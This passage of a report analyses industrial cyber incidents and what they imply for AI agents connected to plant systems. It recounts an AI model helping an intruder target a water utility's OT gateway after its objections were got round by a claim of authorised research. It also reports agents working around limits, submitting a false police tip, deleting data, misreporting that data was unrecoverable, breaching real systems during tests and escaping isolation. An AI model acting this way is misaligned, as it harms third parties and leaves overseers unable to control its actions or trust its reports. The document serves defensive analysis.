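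Norsk Hydro, the Norwegian aluminium producer, lost its office systems in the early hours of 19 March 2019, when malware encrypted its computers worldwide. Hydro isolated all its plants that day and switched to manual work where it could. Its energy and alumina businesses ran normally, and its Norwegian smelters kept running with more manual work. But several plants that roll or extrude aluminium had to stop because they could not connect to their production systems. The company reported no safety incidents.

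Norsk Hydro's extrusion business, which shapes aluminium into parts for carmakers and builders, took weeks to recover. Reuters' *Hydro products unit running at 50 percent after cyber attack* (2019) reported that it was running at half capacity two days after the attack. Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019) put it at 70–80% after a week, except for its Building Systems unit, which was almost at a standstill. Argus Media's *Outage at Hydro Norwegian aluminium plant* later reported that Building Systems had reached only about 60% and that the rest of the extrusion business still relied on many workarounds.

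The businesses were probably affected differently because they need different information to operate. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so its staff can keep working from experience and paper documents. An extrusion plant makes different parts for different customers, and without the order data its staff may not know what to make next. Hydro rebuilt its encrypted machines from intact backups. Any internal divisions it had did not confine the malware to one business. Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019* estimated the loss for the year at 650–750 million Norwegian kroner, and Hydro later put the total at around 800 million, roughly $90 million at the time.

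The third case involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers, which caused them to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had disabled 8.5 million devices by then. Technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Hospitals postponed treatment and airlines grounded flights. Although its aircraft were in working order, Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the changes once it was running again.

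An update from a supplier, CrowdStrike, disabled computers that an airline needed for its physical operations, and a waterworks could be disrupted in the same way. The missing control was a staged release. CrowdStrike had sent this type of update to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to delay new versions of the main program. It promised afterwards to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over them. About 99% of the Windows machines running its software were back online ten days after the failure.

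### Intruders who reached the equipment

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine within half an hour, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. ICS-CERT, then the US government's team for industrial control incidents, helped investigate and published an account two months later. Fraudulent emails had put malware on the companies' computers, and the companies believed the intruders had obtained valid logins before the attack. The intruders then used remote access to operate the breakers much as an employee would.

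The intruders gained access with credentials and then sent ordinary commands to the breakers. The breakers could not distinguish an intruder's commands from an operator's, and remote access did not require a second proof of identity. The intruders also damaged the equipment that carried remote commands, but the companies restored power within about six hours because staff could still drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. All three distributors were still operating under constraints when ICS-CERT published its account, long after the blackout had ended.

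In the Triton case of 2017, intruders targeted the safety instrumented system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to the security firm FireEye, they had been in the owner's networks for almost a year before they reached the computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. When they tried to load their own code, redundant processors in the controllers detected a mismatch between their programs and shut the plant down. FireEye judged that the intruders had not intended the shutdown. US prosecutors later said there had been two emergency shutdowns.

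The outcome depended on two independent features of the safety controllers: a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, and the processors' self-check. Staff had left the switch in the position that allowed changes, but the self-check worked, so the plant stopped safely. Neither FireEye nor the prosecutors reported an injury or a release of chemicals. If the code had loaded cleanly, the plant could have kept running with a safety system that no longer protected it, and nobody would have known until the plant passed a limit. FireEye did not publish a recovery time.

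### Poland, December 2025

The Polish incident allows a finer comparison because one campaign hit many sites with different controls on the same day. On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers tried to destroy equipment and data at more than 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturer. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* covers all of these except the smaller heat and power plant.

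At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that the regional grid operators use to monitor and command each site. The operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska warned that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, though losing every affected farm would not have destabilised the national grid that day.

The attackers got in through remote-access equipment that was reachable from the internet and required only a password. Companies in this industry commonly reuse the same accounts and passwords across many sites, so one stolen login may have given access to several. Many of the farms had divided their networks with VLANs, but the attackers had administrator rights on the device that enforced the divisions.

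A different password was enough to protect some of the farms' operator computers. The attackers logged in to and wiped computers that still had the password an installer had set at deployment. Where the password was different, they tried to guess it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. This is unusually direct evidence for an incident report, since the attackers and the date were the same and the main known difference was the password.

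The larger heat plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Investigators found signs of intruders there from March 2025, but could not confirm that one group was behind both the spring and winter activity. The intruders logged in remotely without a second authentication factor and then used the plant company's jump hosts, as its own staff did, which made their sessions look like normal work. In some cases, the remote-access system had stored the login they needed next.

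The attackers eventually gained control of the company's central directory and used it to distribute data-destroying malware. The antivirus software did not recognise the file, but endpoint detection software halted the overwriting of data on more than 100 machines and blocked a modified version of the malware later that day. This software monitors behaviour on each computer and had planted decoy files that trigger an alarm when altered. The attack did not interrupt the company's heat supply.

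At the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the steam turbine and the system that treats its process water stopped at about 7 a.m. Maintenance was under way, so the company assumed that a contractor had made a mistake and told the authorities for information only. CERT Polska knew of the other attacks and investigated anyway. The investigation took more than three months, and CERT Polska published the results in August 2026 as *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

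The attackers reached the heat plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile data network that a regional grid operator ran to communicate with the sites connected to its grid. The network's settings allowed any device on it to contact any other. The attackers found a controller at the plant that still had its factory password and used it to reach the plant's internal network. They also tried twice to log in to the plant's firewall and failed, but they were already behind it.

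The grid operator required each farm to communicate with it over a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a farm to reach the operator's systems. The farm complied, but nobody had set requirements for how staff administered the mobile router at the end of that link, and the attackers used the router's management connection. CERT Polska now advises owners to treat a private mobile network that they cannot inspect as no safer than the internet. It found that the same settings are common in Poland and believes they are widespread abroad.

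The attackers spent 11 days inside the plant's network before acting. On the day of the attack, they were active from about 5:30 to 10:10 a.m. They put controllers into a stopped state, locked them with new passwords and made ten network devices unreachable. Staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still present. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, and the outage was short enough that customers did not lose heat or electricity.

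### Comparison by route

| Incident | Main route | What interrupted operations | Outcome | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Credential | Intruders opened breakers | About 225,000 customers without power | Within about 6 hours; constraints for months |
| Triton, 2017 | Credential | Safety controllers tripped after tampering | Two emergency shutdowns | No published figure from FireEye |
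| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Dependency | Plants lost production systems; company isolated its sites | Extrusion at 50% after two days | Several weeks |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Dependency | Operators stopped the pipeline as a precaution | 5,500 miles out of service | Restart began after about 5.5 days |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Dependency | Faulty update crashed computers | About 7,000 flights cancelled at Delta | 5 days at Delta |
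| Poland, 2025: wind and solar farms | Credential | Intruders damaged controllers | Grid operators lost contact; generation continued | No generation to restore |
| Poland, 2025: larger heat plant | Credential | Endpoint detection blocked the malware | Heat supply continued | No heat supply to restore |
| Poland, 2025: smaller heat plant | Credential | Intruders stopped controllers | Turbine and water treatment stopped; heat supply continued | Short outage; repairs began within about half an hour |

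Intruders commanded or altered control equipment in three of the six incidents: Ukraine, Triton and Poland. Lost computer services contributed to the other three. Hydro and Delta lost services they relied on. Colonial's operators stopped the process themselves, but the company needed such services to restart.

Interruptions lasted longer in the cases where nobody had touched the equipment. Ukrainian electricity customers lost power for hours and the Polish heat plant's customers noticed nothing, while Colonial, Hydro and Delta took days or weeks to recover. This may be because office systems take more work to repair. An engineer can close a breaker by hand or reload a controller from a backup, but rebuilding thousands of office computers takes a long time, and the plant may need several of them at once. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and the comparison doesn't account for danger.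 Triton could have caused an explosion or a toxic release, which would have been worse than any number of cancelled flights.

The table contains no pure example of the command route, because everyone who sent a harmful command had first gained unauthorised access. None of the incidents began with an office program making a bad change using permissions its owner had given it, which is the failure to expect from the water utility's scheduling agent. Perhaps few companies have given office software that kind of permission, or perhaps such errors do occur and plants record them as operating mistakes.

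The data route is missing too. Its nearest well-documented precedent is the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, in which about 50 million people lost power. Alarm software had failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its operators did not know. The joint US and Canadian investigation found that for over an hour they trusted screens that showed nothing wrong while power lines failed. But that software was in the control room. Cases in which bad analysis from the office misled operators are much harder to find, because a poor forecast that somebody followed seldom looks like a security incident.

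### Failures that never become cases

This evidence can't show how often a boundary control works. Suppose 100 companies suffer an office compromise, and their DMZs keep 95 of the intruders out of the plant. If all five failures but only one success become public, five of the six published cases are failures. DMZs then appear to fail 83% of the time, when their true failure rate is 5%. Companies also keep quiet about some failures, so the real numbers of successes and failures are both unknown. The case of the larger Polish heat plant is valuable mainly because it is a rare published example of a control that held, and it became public because the rest of the campaign did.

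The smaller plant shows that a failure can go unrecorded even when the owner hides nothing. Without the attacks elsewhere that day, its shutdown might still be attributed to a contractor's error. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* contrasts CERT Polska's request for reports of unexplained failures with the more limited reporting duties under NIS2. The difference matters for agents because a wrong set point from an approved account would look even more like a routine mistake than this attack did.

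Evidence was also lost at the smaller plant. The attackers destroyed the data on the controller they had entered through, and staff erased the logs on the controllers they were trying to recover by resetting them to factory settings. Investigators could reconstruct the attackers' route partly because one router's older software kept some records through a reset. Even after months of work, they could not establish how the attackers had obtained that router's password. Restoring service quickly was clearly the right priority in December, but plants that want to learn from a failure need to store logs on separate machines.

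The surviving accounts come from people and companies with a stake in how the incidents are judged. Blount was defending his company before Congress, and Hydro was writing for investors. Some of their figures, such as how long the fuel stopped flowing, are easy to check against public events, but their judgements of which controls worked are harder to verify. Where several controls were missing at once, as at the Polish wind farms, nobody can say with confidence which one would have been enough.

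### What carries over to AI agents

The lessons about dependency apply almost unchanged to AI agents. A server that a plant needs is just as unavailable whether an intruder encrypted it, a supplier crashed it or the company's own agent deleted it. In all three cases, Hydro's smelters would have coped well but its extrusion plants would not have. The CrowdStrike failure most resembles an agent's error, because trusted software with deep access did damage while doing its job. A company that runs one model in many agents could have the same problem if the supplier changed the model for all of them at once. Introducing changes at a few sites first would limit the harm in both cases.

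Colonial's dilemma also applies to AI agents, which may make it more common. Suppose the water utility discovers that an attacker has hijacked its office agent, and staff must decide whether to keep pumping. If they have a current record of every account and connection the agent can use, they may be able to decide within minutes. Without that record, the cautious choice is to stop or isolate the plant, which interrupts the water supply even if the agent never sent a command to OT.

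Controls that work regardless of who makes a request should also remain useful. The separate passwords at some Polish farms, the safety controllers' self-check and the manual breakers in Ukraine would work the same way against software. The key switch would also have worked if someone had turned it. Endpoint detection responded to the destruction of files and did not need to recognise the program responsible. It might be less effective against an agent that has permission to delete files, if staff have set the detection software to trust that agent.

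Other reassuring parts of the record depend on intruders working at human speed. One group spent 11 days in the smaller Polish heat plant, and another spent almost a year in the Triton victim's networks. The owners mostly failed to use that time, but a weekly review of logs could in principle have caught either group. Colonial finished its shutdown more than an hour after discovering the ransom note. An intruder as fast as the AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory test could have reached the control network well before then.

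Recovery may also depend on how quickly an attacker reacts. The Polish staff reloaded their controllers successfully while the attackers were still connected. An intruder's agent could check continuously for repaired machines and stop them again, so plants would be wise to cut the connection before restoring them. An errant agent might do the same without hostile intent if its task was to keep the equipment in the state it had chosen.

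Some Polish equipment may have survived only because the attackers' automation was crude. At the wind and solar farms, the attack went through devices in order of network address and stopped at the first failure in each part of the network. At the heat plant, attempts to reach some motor drives failed, most likely because the attackers had not finished their reconnaissance. Unlike a fixed script, an AI agent can read the error and try something else, so a device that escaped the December 2025 attack should not be considered protected.

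## Intrusions in which attackers used AI near control systems

In January 2026 an attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Two commercial AI models did much of the technical work, and one of them found a system linking the office to the plant. The attacker tried and failed to enter that system. Later cases have caused more damage, but the evidence that AI contributed to them is weaker.

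### The Monterrey water utility

According to Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental*, the security company Gambit Security learned what had happened only after it recovered material from servers the attacker controlled. Gambit concluded that one operator had broken into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. It then asked Dragos to help with the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the company analysed more than 350 artefacts, mostly malicious AI-written scripts.

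The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the software for it, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the collected data and produce reports in Spanish. Dragos found nothing new in the techniques, many of which are publicly documented, but the speed stood out. Claude did in hours what would normally take days or weeks, revising its tools whenever something failed.

Once inside the office network, the attacker had Claude survey it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, a platform that carries data between OT and office systems and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. The attacker had not asked for OT systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude still classed the gateway as a valuable target because of its link to critical infrastructure and recommended prioritizing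 it. This happened within hours of the first access to the office network, and the attacker had shown no meaningful knowledge of OT.

A single password protected the gateway. Claude compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated login attempts, all of which failed. The attacker then stole data elsewhere. According to SOCRadar, the utility lost about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 supplier bids. Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had entered the OT environment.

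This attacker was using Claude as an agent, and the idea of targeting OT came from Claude. If Claude had not pointed out the gateway, the attacker would probably have stolen office records and left.

### Which control held at Monterrey

Computers on the office network could open the gateway's login page, so network separation had failed, but the attacker could not log in. Claude's password lists combined factory passwords with credentials specific to the utility, so staff had apparently changed the original password and had not reused one the attacker already knew. The same precaution protected some operator computers at the Polish wind and solar farms.

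There is fairly firm evidence that the attempts failed, but much less about why. A strong password, a limit on repeated attempts or a fault in Claude's script could all have looked much the same to the attacker. It is also unclear what the attacker could have done after logging in. Such a platform can control equipment as well as display readings, but an owner may set it up for viewing only.

The finding that nobody entered OT has a similar weakness. Material from the attacker's servers is good evidence of what the attacker did with the AI models, but it might not show what the attacker did by hand from another computer. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the utility's own logs, if it kept any, would be better evidence.

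Parts of the wider campaign are in dispute. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations, while Gambit counted nine. Neither disagreement affects the account of the gateway.

Claude's safeguards failed to stop the attacker. Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). The attacker got past later objections by presenting the work as authorised security research. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, but the attacker already had the data.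 A utility cannot choose which model an intruder uses, so it cannot rely on these safeguards for defence.

### The August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers

Attackers can bypass the office network if a controller is reachable from the internet. This is the main concern of *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a joint advisory that the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA released on 19 August 2026. The agencies describe attackers who look for exposed PLCs that run outdated software or are poorly protected. The attackers use AI to write scripts from public information and disguise them as legitimate monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a PLC's memory and program.

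The most heavily targeted sectors are critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The controllers at risk include some built for safety functions, so a plant's last automatic protection could be exposed as well as its ordinary controls. The agencies also warn that the activity extends beyond Siemens equipment.

The agencies believe the attackers are probably studying their targets and refining their tools to disrupt operations later. The advisory calls the threat active and "not a theoretical risk", but it reports no damage and names no attackers or victims. It also does not explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. They may have good reasons to withhold that evidence, but outsiders cannot check the claim without it.

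1898 & Co.'s *Active threat targeting Siemens S7 Series programmable logic controllers* notes that the advisory names no new vulnerability. The change is in who can attack and how quickly. In this case AI wrote the scripts, whereas an agent would operate inside a network and choose its next step.

The agencies recommend several measures:

- Owners should list all their PLCs, install security updates after testing them, and make sure that none is reachable from the internet.
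- They should separate IT from OT with a DMZ, and use one-way gateways for historian data where appropriate.
- Only authorised engineering workstations should be able to program a PLC, and all remote access to OT should require a second proof of identity.
- Staff should watch for commands that change a PLC outside maintenance windows, and for changes without a matching work order.

Some owners do not know that their PLC is exposed, because a supplier or contractor set up the remote access. If a contractor had fitted a modem to the water tower's PLC, for example, an attacker could use it to bypass the DMZ and the broker, leaving only protection at the equipment itself, such as the float switch.

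### Physical damage with an uncertain AI role

On 11 and 12 October 2026, attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops in France. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports fires, damaged equipment and food losses estimated in the tens of millions of euros. The retailers' early figures, given in McLaughlin's *A new cold war* (2026), added up to no more than 300 shops. In November, France blamed a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

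Recorded Future, a threat intelligence firm, has been tracking a group that it considers likely to be part of that unit. In October it found that servers the group probably uses held software for reaching several AI models through one interface. It also saw traffic between the group's network and servers that host Claude. But it has not confirmed any specific misuse of Claude or independently tied the group's servers to the French attack.

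Sabin (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*, that the role of AI in the refrigeration attacks remains unresolved. An Israeli incident responder thinks AI helped the attackers understand the equipment quickly. Claroty, which sells OT security, showed that this is at least possible by using AI to recreate six months of its own manual research on one of the affected brands in 28 minutes, for about $6. But Claroty already knew what there was to find, so an attacker starting from nothing might need longer.

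There is much stronger evidence that the attackers relied on exposed devices than that they used AI. The same group, often called CyberAv3ngers, has also attacked water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) traces the group's progress from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls, and finds that it relies on controllers and other devices that are reachable from the internet.

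Attacks on US water utilities last summer reportedly affected at least 12 states. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* reports that crews in Minnesota kept the water running with manual procedures and that officials said its quality was unaffected. Iran is suspected there too, but a suspected link to attackers who use AI elsewhere is not evidence that they used it in Minnesota.

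### AI agents in office networks

The evidence that attackers use AI agents is stronger for office systems than for control systems. In November, Switzerland's cyber security agency confirmed the country's first attacks with AI agents, five in all. Three targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. Industrial Cyber Brief, an AI-powered digest of other outlets' news, reported this in *Swiss agency confirms AI-assisted attacks breached critical infrastructure operators* (2026). The article does not identify the victims or report that anyone reached OT.

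Gambit found a similar case in June. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that a suspected ransomware operator, whose victims included an Australian energy utility, used Claude's coding agent during intrusions into six organisations. Ransomware on office systems can stop a plant that depends on them, as happened at Colonial Pipeline and Norsk Hydro, so this kind of intruder is dangerous even with no interest in OT.

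SOC Prime's *AI Across the Cyber Intrusion Lifecycle* (2026), a summary of the same Gambit research, notes that attackers' use of AI can cause accidental network outages through automated changes to settings. An intruder's agent that was only looking for files could therefore disrupt a plant through the dependency route.

Tools for such attacks are spreading. Recorded Future observed 1,506 servers running one open-source hacking agent on 21 October and 2,978 on 19 November. The counts do not show how many were used in attacks, and some servers may belong to legitimate testers. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reports that attackers have used this agent and similar ones for intrusions at machine speed. CISA has published a guide to defending against them. Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026) lists critical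 infrastructure organisations among those affected.

Attackers also target the equipment that guards the boundary. Between August and October, Recorded Future saw servers linked to the Iranian group probing or trying to exploit firewalls in six Middle Eastern countries, all of a brand that often protects OT networks. Amazon reported in February that a small group of hackers had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries.

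### Whether AI adds a new industrial capability

Dragos concluded from the Monterrey intrusion that current AI models bring no new capability specific to industrial systems, but make OT more visible to attackers already in the office network. It added that it had not seen AI carry out attacks on industrial systems autonomously.

The first conclusion is right about techniques, since guessing passwords is an old method and the Siemens advisory also relies on known weaknesses, but it is less reassuring about attackers. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that a model which can recognise an industrial gateway and explain its importance supplies the know-how whose absence used to limit this kind of attack. That capability was new to the person who broke into the Monterrey utility, although specialists had possessed it for years.

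Dragos similarly observes that far more attackers work in IT than in OT. To illustrate why this matters with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 intruders a year get into the office networks of companies with plants, and 2% of them know enough to try for OT. If boundary controls stop 95% of those 20 attempts, one intruder reaches a plant. If AI leads half of the 1,000 to try, the same controls let 25 of the 500 through. To let only one through, the controls would have to stop 99.8%.

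The observation about autonomy is going out of date faster. Dragos made it in spring 2026 about models available the previous winter, and attackers have since used agents against infrastructure operators' office systems. It may still be true of OT itself, where no public case yet shows an agent conducting an attack on its own, though laboratory results are less reassuring.

Geopolitics accounts for more of the recent rise in industrial hacking than AI does. Sean Tufts of Claroty told Sabin that Iranian hackers had "taken the gloves off". Some of these attacks would have happened without AI.

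### Detection or fewer paths

Dragos also concludes that prevention alone will become less effective as models improve. It still considers firewalls, segmentation, password changes and updates necessary, but wants owners to monitor their OT networks too and be ready to respond when prevention fails. Dragos sells OT monitoring and advertises its platform on the page that offers its Monterrey report. In *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, also encourages utilities to prioritise early detection and response, but it bases its summary on Dragos's findings.

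Benny Czarny, chief executive of OPSWAT, draws the opposite lesson from the Siemens advisory. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) that better AI detection is not enough and that owners should "stop giving attackers a path to the critical system in the first place". OPSWAT also sells security products, including ones that control the flow of data into plants, so both sides have a commercial interest.

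The Monterrey intrusion gives little direct support to Dragos's second conclusion. A preventive control stopped the attacker, and a stricter one would have made the login page unreachable from the office network. As far as the public record shows, detection played no part in stopping the intrusion. An alarm might still have helped, because repeated failed logins on an industrial gateway are easy to notice, but only if someone could have responded within hours.

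Removing a connection also becomes more useful relative to alarms as attacks get faster, because defenders have less time to respond to an alarm, while a missing connection blocks commands however fast the attacker is. The French shops and the exposed Siemens controllers needed this remedy more than any other.

Dragos's case for monitoring is stronger where a connection has to stay. The water utility needs to get readings out of the plant and may need to give a supplier access. If attackers try those connections more often, a few attempts will probably succeed, and staff need to find out before the tower runs dry. Monitoring can also reveal the contractor's modem that nobody recorded. The five agencies ask owners both to monitor connections and to close those they don't need, but an owner with little money would do better to start with the closures, which also leave fewer connections to monitor.

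## Reports of agents exceeding their instructions in IT systems

The Monterrey attacker used AI models against someone else's network. Agents have also entered systems, deleted data and submitted false information without an attacker, while working on tasks from their own users or developers. Most of the detailed reports come from the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest concern consumer or programming software. None of these agents is known to have had an account on a plant's systems, so any comparison with the water utility is an inference.

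### Web forms and bookings

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for reading web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. It attributes most cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

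In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

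Suppose the water utility has a similar web form for reporting leaks, and an agent submits a false report of a burst main. An operator who believes it might close a valve and cut off water to a district. The false report travels by the data route, which no firewall or diode blocks. The important control is the operator's habit of checking flow and pressure readings before acting.

Persistence is more worrying on the command route. Suppose the broker rejects an out-of-range set point from the scheduling agent. A persistent agent might look for another way to get the same result, such as using a second account or asking an agent with wider permissions. The range check therefore protects the tower only if the broker is the agent's only path into the plant. Repeated rejections are also a warning sign, so the utility could suspend the agent's access after a few.

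Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Cutting access is easier to rely on than changing the training because it does not depend on the model behaving well.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted on 11 August that an AI assistant had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, identifies the model as Claude. The assistant could not undo the removal and told the user that the other customer would have to rejoin at the end of the list. According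 to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, nobody appears to have contacted that customer.

An agent that books pump maintenance at the utility might cancel another crew's booking when asked to find an earlier slot for one pump. If the control room relies on the same schedule, an operator could start that crew's pump while a technician is working on it. The error again travels by the data route, but here it could kill the technician. The best protection is the technician's own padlock on the pump's electrical isolator, since no booking system can remove it. The utility could also require human approval before an agent changes anyone else's booking.

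### Deletions and outages

Agents that write and run software have destroyed data while using permissions their owners gave them. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he later did. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began separating its customers' test databases from their live ones.

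The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that one of Amazon's cloud services had been interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025, after the company's own coding agent deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error instead of AI, because an engineer had broader permissions than expected. Both explanations can be true, since the agent chose a destructive solution and the permissions let it carry that solution out.

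A similar deletion at the water utility would affect the control room through the dependency route if it removed something operators need, such as their login records. Separate accounts for test and live systems would make this less likely, and a plant with its own login service would not be affected. Lemkin's experience also suggests that staff should try to restore the data themselves before accepting an agent's claim that it is gone.

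Anthropic has described another deletion, which happened during a cybersecurity exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but it found a real one with the same name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic concluded that the model had recognised the company as real but assumed it was a permitted target because the model could reach it from the exercise network. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

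The same confusion could arise at a utility that trains staff on a simulated copy of its plant. An agent told to reset the simulation might find the real tower under the same name and reset that instead. If the agent's account worked on both systems, its credentials would let the mistaken reset through. The utility should therefore give the simulator its own accounts and keep it in a zone with no conduit to the live controllers. Clear labels would help the agent tell the two systems apart, but the separate accounts and lack of a conduit would stop it from resetting the real tower even if it confused them.

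### Isolation that failed

The Opus 4.7 case was one of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests from the same outside partner. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. A third model stopped after identifying its target as real. It may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most of Anthropic's replays.

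Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models' written reasoning referred to the internet as a simulation. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had also interpreted the evidence with bias and acted recklessly. Mythos 5 usually continued even when researchers made the signs of a real network clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been isolated as intended.

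OpenAI had a different isolation failure on 20 September 2026. An agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It later gave 1 October as the pause's end date. Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the pause did not affect public products and that OpenAI would not resume the stopped run.

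A utility could make the same kind of mistake. Its managers might approve an office agent because the network diagram shows no path from the agent to the plant, but a contractor may have left a connection in place. An agent looking for a missing reading might find that connection and reach a controller that accepts any well-formed command. Whether the failure counts as a credential or a command route depends on whether the controller requires a login. Either way, the utility needs to test the actual separation as well as check the diagram.

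OpenAI's incident also raises the question of how to stop an agent, because the company's kill switch failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wants organisations to have a way to interrupt or halt their agents. At the utility, the simplest way to do this might be to disable the agent's account at the broker, which would work even if the agent's own software did not respond to a stop command.

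Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. A utility that tells an agent to "work only on the billing system" but gives it an account for the whole network would likewise be relying on the agent to respect the limit.

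### How long people took to notice

| Event | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training run, September 2026 | Automated monitoring | Alert within 15 minutes; human reviewers notified 3 minutes later |
| Gym booking, reported August 2026 | The agent's own message to its user | Short for the user; the removed customer may never have found out |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Anthropic notified the police | 81 days for the police |
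| Anthropic's earliest test incident, January 2026 | A later search of stored records | About seven months |

The shortest measured delay comes from OpenAI, which had built monitoring for this purpose and had tightened its procedures in August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the new tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run. A pause could therefore come an hour after detection. In the earlier tank example, the water would still be well short of the trip by then, but a faster process might already have passed its limit.

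Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. Qianlong reports that two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Plant operators might also miss a harmful change if it came from an approved account.

Anthropic found its incidents because it had kept records of what its models did. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the January incident because the set left out some tests with internet access. After finding that incident in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other case of similar severity. A utility has far fewer records to search, but it can find incidents this way only if it has kept records of what its agents did.

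Monitoring can also fail if it relies on the agent's explanations. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the network as simulated. Monitors that watch and block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. An operator who approves set points based on an agent's summary could be misled in the same way.

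### Whether the behaviour would carry over to OT

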